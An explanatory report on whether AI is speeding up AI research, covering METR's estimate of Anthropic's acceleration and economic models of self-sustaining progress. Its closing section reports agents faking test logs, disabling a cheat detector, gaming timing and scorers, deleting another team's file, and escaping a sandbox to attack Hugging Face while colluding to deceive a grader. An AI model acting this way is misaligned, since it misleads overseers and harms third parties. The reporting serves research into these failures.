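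Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing" its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sounds broader than METR's finding, which concerns how well models do on well-specified tasks. METR is unsure how far the finding extends to other work.

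### The index behind the estimate

The public part of METR's case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original to combine many benchmarks into one score.

The index borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assigns each AI model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. A common formula is

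expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap to link them. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party guide.

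Acceleration can be measured by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. METR's main estimate of this ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This suggests that Anthropic's progress on the index was nearly twice as fast after October 2025 as before.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters so much for strong models because, when models solve almost every task, a tiny difference in scores can mean a large difference in estimated ability. With *a* set to 1 in the formula, one more point of ability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the scale, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% near the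 top. METR notes that models are getting closer to solving almost every task in Anthropic's benchmarks.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the baseline.

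### One jump or a faster trend

A single unusually good model can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one year a new model adds another 9. The index gains 19 points that year, then 10 again the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the trend.

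The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, because they extend the record beyond the jump and scores kept rising quickly. METR dated each one to when most Anthropic staff could use it. According to Mowshowitz, the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

The choice of baseline could still distort the result. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. But Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, close to the start of METR's baseline period. If Anthropic followed that industry trend, METR is comparing the past year with a period that was already fast.

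### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Models could improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The most obvious is faster growth in training compute, which should speed up improvement even if a company's research doesn't change. METR is confident that this did not cause the acceleration.

Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speedup, and one researcher thought it was probably the biggest. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. METR concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

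On the simplest reading, an index that rises 1.9 times as fast as before has gained 0.9 times the old rate. AI would account for 0.72 of that 0.9, so without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

But the effects of hiring and AI can't be fully separated. Suppose that hiring alone would make progress 1.3 times as fast and AI alone 1.5 times, and that the two effects multiply. Together they make progress 1.95 times as fast, a gain of 0.95. Hiring alone accounts for 0.3 of that gain and AI alone for 0.5. The remaining 0.15 arises only because the new employees also use AI, so an analyst could credit it to either.

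This is the weakest part of METR's inference. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same people and ideas but without Claude. Ruling out training compute also doesn't show how much the gain depended on extra compute for experiments, which researchers need to test more ideas. And progress can speed up sharply for other reasons. The 90% acceleration in 2024 that Epoch AI reported roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code at the time. A similar change in training methods could have contributed to the latest speedup.

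METR's 80% figure also mostly reflects AI that helps people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to.

### Twelve times the speed, twice the progress

Staff can feel 12 times faster even though models improve only twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms.

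Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much labour would have to speed up to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, then with the same compute, the labour speedup has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about the overall gain, Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up 4 to 9 times.

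The same reasoning can run forwards. The table assumes that algorithms account for 70% of normal progress and that their rate of improvement rises with the square root of the labour speedup:

progress = 0.3 + 0.7 × √(labour speedup)

| Speedup of research labour | Resulting rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 2× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 1.7× |
| 6× | 2.0× |
| 12× | 2.7× |

The top row is close to an estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's argument for an uplift above 2 would likewise imply a much smaller gain in the models.

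Cotra adds that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up a doubled rate now takes a labour speedup of perhaps 10 times. This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and the polls are too imprecise to confirm it. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right, the formula in the table gives a required labour speedup of only about 2.5.

### What Anthropic removed

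METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI are also missing. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't properly check that conclusion either.

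Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check. METR had the right to disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, and did so. It also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

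If all the evidence had been published, other experts could have tested the 80% estimate against it, though that might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it.

In an earlier case, Anthropic's public risk report gave outsiders a less precise estimate than the private version. The public report, released in August 2026, said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review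 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Looking for discoveries

Public discoveries are one kind of evidence that a company can't redact. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Unlike lines of code and staff surveys, these records measure finished results.

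Public indicators also have weaknesses. A rise in reported software flaws may mean that models find flaws more easily, but it may also mean that more people are looking. A discovery in mathematics shows what AI can do but doesn't make the next model better. New algorithms are closer to the work of AI companies, but companies have good reason to keep their best training methods secret, so public data could show no change while private progress sped up.

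### The sceptical readings

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in September 2026 he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. In Naam's view, benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does real research, and large gains in AI's output bring sharply diminishing returns. To maintain the pace, developers also need exponentially more resources and may need better AI. If so, AI could do a growing share of the research without speeding up overall progress.

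Naam wrote this before METR published evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models. If METR is right, AI is now doing more than maintaining the old pace, but a doubling is far from a runaway process. Naam's point that ideas get harder to find also appears in Cotra's much more alarming analysis. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and calls for better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay, takes no side and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is advancing very quickly either way.

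Salvaggio challenges METR's evidence itself. The benchmarks contain tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers train models on this kind of task by rewarding correct answers. METR doesn't disclose which tests the index includes. Better scores may therefore mean that models are getting better at checkable work and little else.

Salvaggio's main example is an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference but not yet published. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio also argues that many copies of the same model tend to converge on the same ideas, as Anthropic's agents did when people gave them no separate directions.

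These are good reasons to doubt that AI could run the whole research process alone, but METR doesn't claim that it can. It limits its estimate to well-specified tasks, and the acceleration it describes requires only that AI run experiments quickly while people decide what to try. Much AI research is also checkable work, such as making training code faster. Salvaggio himself accepts that training on checkable answers explains the new abilities without diminishing them.

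Salvaggio also points out that the assessment came out shortly before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when a finding of rapid progress could attract investors. He describes METR's report as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR took no payment for it. Anthropic's public estimate in August was more cautious than its private one, so the company doesn't seem to always exaggerate its speed. But Anthropic chose what METR could see and what readers could see. No other developer has yet opened its records to a comparable assessment of how much AI speeds up its research.

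## Economic models of whether the gains can sustain themselves

A company can double its rate of progress once, by giving its researchers better tools, and then continue at the new rate. Alternatively, each improvement can bring the next one sooner, so that the rate keeps rising. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before fits either pattern. In economic models, a threshold separates the two patterns, and it depends on quantities that AI companies could measure but mostly keep private.

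### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues begin with a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Its central variable is algorithmic efficiency, A. When A doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. How quickly researchers raise A depends partly on how high it already is. Better algorithms can help them find more improvements, but researchers also tend to find the easy ones first.

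An elasticity, e, measures the balance between these two effects. It is the percentage by which the yearly improvement rises when A is 1% higher and nothing else changes. If e is constant, the yearly improvement is proportional to A^e, and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = (starting rate) × A^(e − 1)

The table assumes that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year.

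| Level of A | Growth rate with e = 0.5 | With e = 1 | With e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 100% | 158% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 251% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 100% | 398% |

With e = 0.5, the first tenfold gain takes 4.3 years and the next takes 13.7. With e = 1, every tenfold gain takes 2.3 years. With e = 1.2, the first three tenfold gains take 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 years, even though the number of researchers stays constant. This self-sustaining acceleration requires e to be greater than 1.

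If e stayed at 1.2 forever, A would become infinite after five years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Real algorithms have limits, so e would eventually have to fall, but even a short period above 1 could bring large changes.

In traditional industries, e is well below 1. AI adds a second route by which better algorithms can speed up research, because they make AI more capable and more capable AI does more of the research. The strength of this route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the two routes add up:

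e = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research output by 0.8%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is below 1, so progress slows unless the company adds staff or chips. If AI became twice as useful in research, the total would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1, and progress would accelerate without more staff or chips. If extra capability did nothing for research, the product would be zero however fast the algorithms improved, leaving only the direct effect of 0.3.

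### A threshold of 15% and a rough estimate of 9%

To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* and assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At those rates, research effort has to rise by 1% for every 1% gain in efficiency to keep the growth rate steady.

A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a one-point increase takes a gain of about 15%. For AI alone to supply the extra research effort needed, each point must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

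The current figure comes from a longer comparison, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In the March 2026 survey, Anthropic's research staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, or about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

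Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. But the gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. It assumes that the staff's estimate is accurate and that a gain in labour raises all research effort by the same proportion, although that effort also includes experiments. If labour accounts for half of research effort, quadrupling labour only doubles the total, and the figure falls to about 4% per point. The staff were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

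An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity rose by a factor of 1.5 over the first eight points and reached four times its original level after the next eight. The first eight points would have added about 5% each and the last eight about 13% each, close to the threshold. The October staff polls at Anthropic gave a speedup of 12 times for a stronger model, so analysts would have to spread that gain over more than 16 points.

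The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, which vary partly with the size of the training runs and with whether the estimate covers only pre-training or every stage of development. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But if research effort had also grown tenfold, the threshold would return to 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so tripling may now be far too low an estimate of the growth in research effort.

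Better data could narrow these ranges. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models since 2024, their research spending on staff, experiments and inference, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial in which some researchers use a newer model and others an older one. This would measure how much extra capability adds to research, the link with the least evidence.

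### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The calibration treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and experiments. A company could run millions of AI researchers and still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whether this stops an acceleration depends on how well one input can replace the other.

Two inputs are substitutes if a company can easily use more of one to make up for less of the other. For example, researchers might make up for running fewer experiments by designing them more carefully. The inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other, as when every new idea needs a large test run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

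If both inputs carry equal weight, a standard formula for research effort is

effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute × labour.

| Increase in labour | Effort with σ = 0.5 | With σ = 1 | With σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
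| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | At most 2 times | No limit | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a case in which AI completely replaces human researchers while hardware stays fixed. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if algorithmic improvements become easier to find so quickly that a fixed human team could also cause an explosion. They consider this fairly implausible. An explosion requires much less if σ is above 1, because the growing number of AI researchers can outweigh the rising difficulty of the work.

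### Why the same records give opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much compute and labour the companies used with the price of compute and researchers' wages. When they measured compute in ordinary operations, σ was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. When they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

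The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls by 90% and the largest models need 100 times as many operations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout this period. If the relevant price is that of an operation, they were choosing to use compute in place of staff as it got cheaper, which suggests that the two are substitutes. The growing share suggests that they are complements if the relevant price is that of a full-size experiment, because companies then paid more for experiments they couldn't do without.

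The data can't settle which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages and chip types. They also assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but keeping it constant means the number of large experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

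The first estimate is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated the price of compute another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although too close to it to show that the inputs are complements.

A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are complements.

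### The case that chips won't stop an acceleration

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that compute is unlikely to block an acceleration in its early stages. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson starts with the opposing case, which borrows values of σ from other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research worked the same way, even unlimited AI labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

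Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model, or stop a test when the early results look bad, and a factory has no equivalent of either.

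Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments with the same compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This might not speed up progress if only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, because those experiments grow along with the models. Davidson argues that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

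This is a good argument against a σ close to zero, but it doesn't rule out a weaker bottleneck. Davidson's case also relies on some skills that current agents lack. In the budget experiments, the agents were slow to recognise failing work and often didn't rank the best experiments highest. If σ is between about 0.83 and 1, the range Davidson considers most likely, the bottleneck would hardly matter until AI labour had grown by several powers of ten.

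Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. Such an explosion here means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what could happen after AI fully automates AI research. It builds on a report by Daniel Eth and Davidson and assumes that σ is exactly 1. In the simulation, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would then happen within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years.

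The result depends heavily on r, the number of times software doubles when total research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raise it to 2.8 because better training makes models more capable as well as more numerous, then to 4 to account for improvements made after pre-training. They lower it to 3 and then 1.7 because the supply of compute would be fixed, and to 1.2 because returns will probably diminish further. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

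Most of these steps are judgements, and the final value is only slightly above 1. It corresponds to labour and experiments each having half the weight in research. If labour had a third of the weight and nothing else changed, r would be 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

### Gains that need larger training runs

Some new algorithms help small models only a little and large models much more. Analysts who measure such an algorithm while companies are increasing training compute may credit it with gains that would disappear if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues construct an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually do nothing unless training compute also rises.

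Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match that model, so the efficiency gain seems to be about 3.3-fold. But when the company tests the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the gain is only 2.5-fold, because the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result.

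In this example, the measured growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter. Using the lower rate in the calibration would raise the threshold from 15% to about 20%. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably compare models released only months apart, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. Only the companies have the data to check this. Researchers might also find more methods that work well on small runs if they could no longer count on larger ones.

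In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that progress depends less on larger training runs than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to a Chinese report on the statement, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time.

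Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress may keep speeding up even if training runs grow only a little, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

This weakens the argument that training compute is a bottleneck, but not the argument that compute for experiments is one. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to explore ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. A company may be able to train its best model with a modest amount of compute only because it has already used far more on experiments to find out how.

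### How laboratories divide their compute

In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training runs of models it released, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments, broadly defined to include all training that didn't directly produce a public model. The estimate excludes compute used to serve customers. Researchers have estimated similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

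There is almost no data on how much of their compute companies use to run AI models that do research. OpenAI's 100-fold increase doesn't show how large this share is now, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting point. A rise from 0.01% to 1% of its research compute would hardly affect its other research, but a rise from 0.5% to 50% would leave only half for that research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

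If experiments already receive 90% of research compute, giving them the remaining 10% would increase their compute by only a ninth and leave none for final training. Better allocation therefore has to come mainly from choosing better experiments, making them smaller and stopping them sooner.

Two rough estimates suggest how much this could help. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, as Forethought reports. This implies that progress rises with about the 0.22 power of compute. A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives compute more weight:

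software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute advantage of about 2.3 times over the best human attempt. If AI could make all of a company's experiments that much more efficient, progress would be about 20% faster by the first estimate and 45% faster by the second. This would be a substantial gain, but removing waste has a limit, since a company that wastes half its compute can at most double the useful part. Further gains have to come from algorithms that reduce the compute each experiment needs.

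How much of the recent acceleration is due to AI also depends on how much compute companies have added. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Suppose AI doubles the output of research labour and the company also doubles its research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, AI alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute would raise this to 2 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, not the 80% METR estimated. An acceleration that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining in the strict sense, because chips are an outside input.

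Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The estimate is rough and assumes that an explosion would otherwise happen.

### Growth spurts and narrow progress

AI will probably speed up some parts of model development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many more resources to test. As a result, progress may come in "growth spurts".

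Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. By Amdahl's law, making the second stage ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and no improvement to that stage alone can more than double the original overall efficiency. While the second stage is improving, e may be above 1 and the acceleration may look self-sustaining. The acceleration ends when the first stage uses nearly all the compute, unless AI learns to improve that stage too.

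A spurt can also end because a technique reaches its limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by several powers of ten and may still improve much further.

AI can also get better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps with AI research, from "broad" capability, which matters to the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. AI could therefore advance very quickly in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while improving slowly at work that needs judgement or hard-to-collect data. Narrow progress could still improve broad capability, for example if AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

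Measures of progress already diverge. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, compared with 149 for o3. 机器之心 also reports a METR analysis that found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration on the index. A model of self-improvement that treats capability as one number can therefore give different answers depending on which measure it uses.

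### Revenue that pays for more chips

The models discussed so far hold the supply of chips fixed. In practice, more capable AI earns more money, which can pay for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that several weak loops can together produce an acceleration. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, spending on training compute and data adds 0.3, and spending on experiments and inference adds 0.2, the total is 1.1, and all three are needed to exceed the threshold of 1.

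This loop already operates inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors provide most of these companies' budgets, so the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now. If investors lost confidence, the loop could weaken even while the models kept improving.

The evidence is weaker for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Companies also need land, electricity and permission to build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American projects because of local opposition. The revenue loop is therefore likely to be slower than one that runs only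 through software.

### A reproduction number for AI research

In an epidemic, each case leads to more than one new case when the reproduction number is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity ÷ rise in difficulty

All three terms refer to the same small improvement in AI's research ability. Suppose this improvement could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that gain is realized because people can't review or test everything the AI produces. If the next improvements are also 8% harder to find, the reproduction number is 0.6 × 10 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the effect fades with each generation of models. If faster review raised the realized share to 90%, the number would be 1.125, and the effect would grow. A company could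 therefore raise the number above 1 by removing a bottleneck, without building a more intelligent model.

Burtsev's threshold is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues', but his model also includes the time an improvement takes to make research better. With a reproduction number of 1.125, an extra gain grows by at most 12.5% per development cycle, however fast the company works in between. At first, this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. A company can also improve its models very quickly by adding staff and chips while its reproduction number stays below 1, so the number can't be inferred to be above or below 1 from the speed of progress alone.

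The number may not stay above 1, because progress gets harder as a research approach nears its limit. In one version of Burtsev's model, difficulty is inversely proportional to the remaining distance to that limit. If the number starts at 2.5 and the other terms stay the same, it falls to 1.25 halfway to the limit and to 1 at 60% of the way. After that, the feedback fades unless researchers find a new approach that moves the limit.

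Laboratories also learn from one another, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two equal companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and each gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Data from a single company therefore can't establish whether the industry as a whole has crossed the threshold. Burtsev's scenarios use illustrative values, and nobody has yet measured these numbers in a real laboratory.

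## How self-changing and self-spending systems have gone wrong

Measured gains are not always real, and compute does not always go to the work its owners chose, though the economic models assume both. Some agents have raised their scores without doing the work, and others have used chips for purposes nobody approved. Agents can also lose safe behaviour as they learn. Some of the evidence comes from tests that researchers staged to see what agents would do, while other cases surprised the people running the system.

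### Scores that rose without the work

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of its DGM system, describes two unplanned cases. In the first, an agent never ran the tests it should have run on its code, but wrote a log showing that they had passed. The log then became part of the text the agent worked from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers then created a score for this fault and asked DGM to improve the score. Many of DGM's solutions addressed the problem, but in some cases DGM got a perfect score by disabling the detection, which its instructions had forbidden. The researchers found out because the archive recorded every edit. Sakana AI doesn't say how often either kind of cheating occurred.

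The agents in METR's NanoGPT runs mistook noise for progress and also produced sham speedups. In early versions of the task, they tried to cheat on the timing, the starting model and the reported result. METR then moved the timing and scoring into files the agents couldn't edit. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still each found a change worth about 0.5% that depended on the exact finishing target, and the project's maintainer rejected both. METR considers such changes a special case of reward hacking, although the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable.

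METR also set aside runs that started from a November 2024 record, because the models seemed to remember improvements that people had made since. A remembered improvement can make the code faster, but it isn't evidence that the agent can discover new ones.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan put each model through 25 staged scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which it cheated. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, undermining the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using.

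| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top don't establish a ranking, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. A developer's choice of model therefore probably affects how often a self-improving system tries to game its evaluator, although these agents weren't editing themselves.

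According to Faisal, OpenAI agents cheating on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

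### How repeated selection strengthens cheating

A system that keeps whichever edit scores best can permanently adopt a rare cheat. Suppose 1% of proposed edits cheat the evaluator and get the top score. If the system tries 20 edits per round and keeps the best, it has an 18% chance of adopting a cheat in the first round and an 87% chance of doing so within ten rounds. Later versions inherit the cheat, and the system would reject an edit that removed it because the score would fall.

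Reinforcement learning can have the same effect on a model's weights. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, cheating earns twice the reward of honest work, and each round of training strengthens behaviour in proportion to its reward. The ratio of cheating to honest attempts then doubles every round. Cheating makes up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

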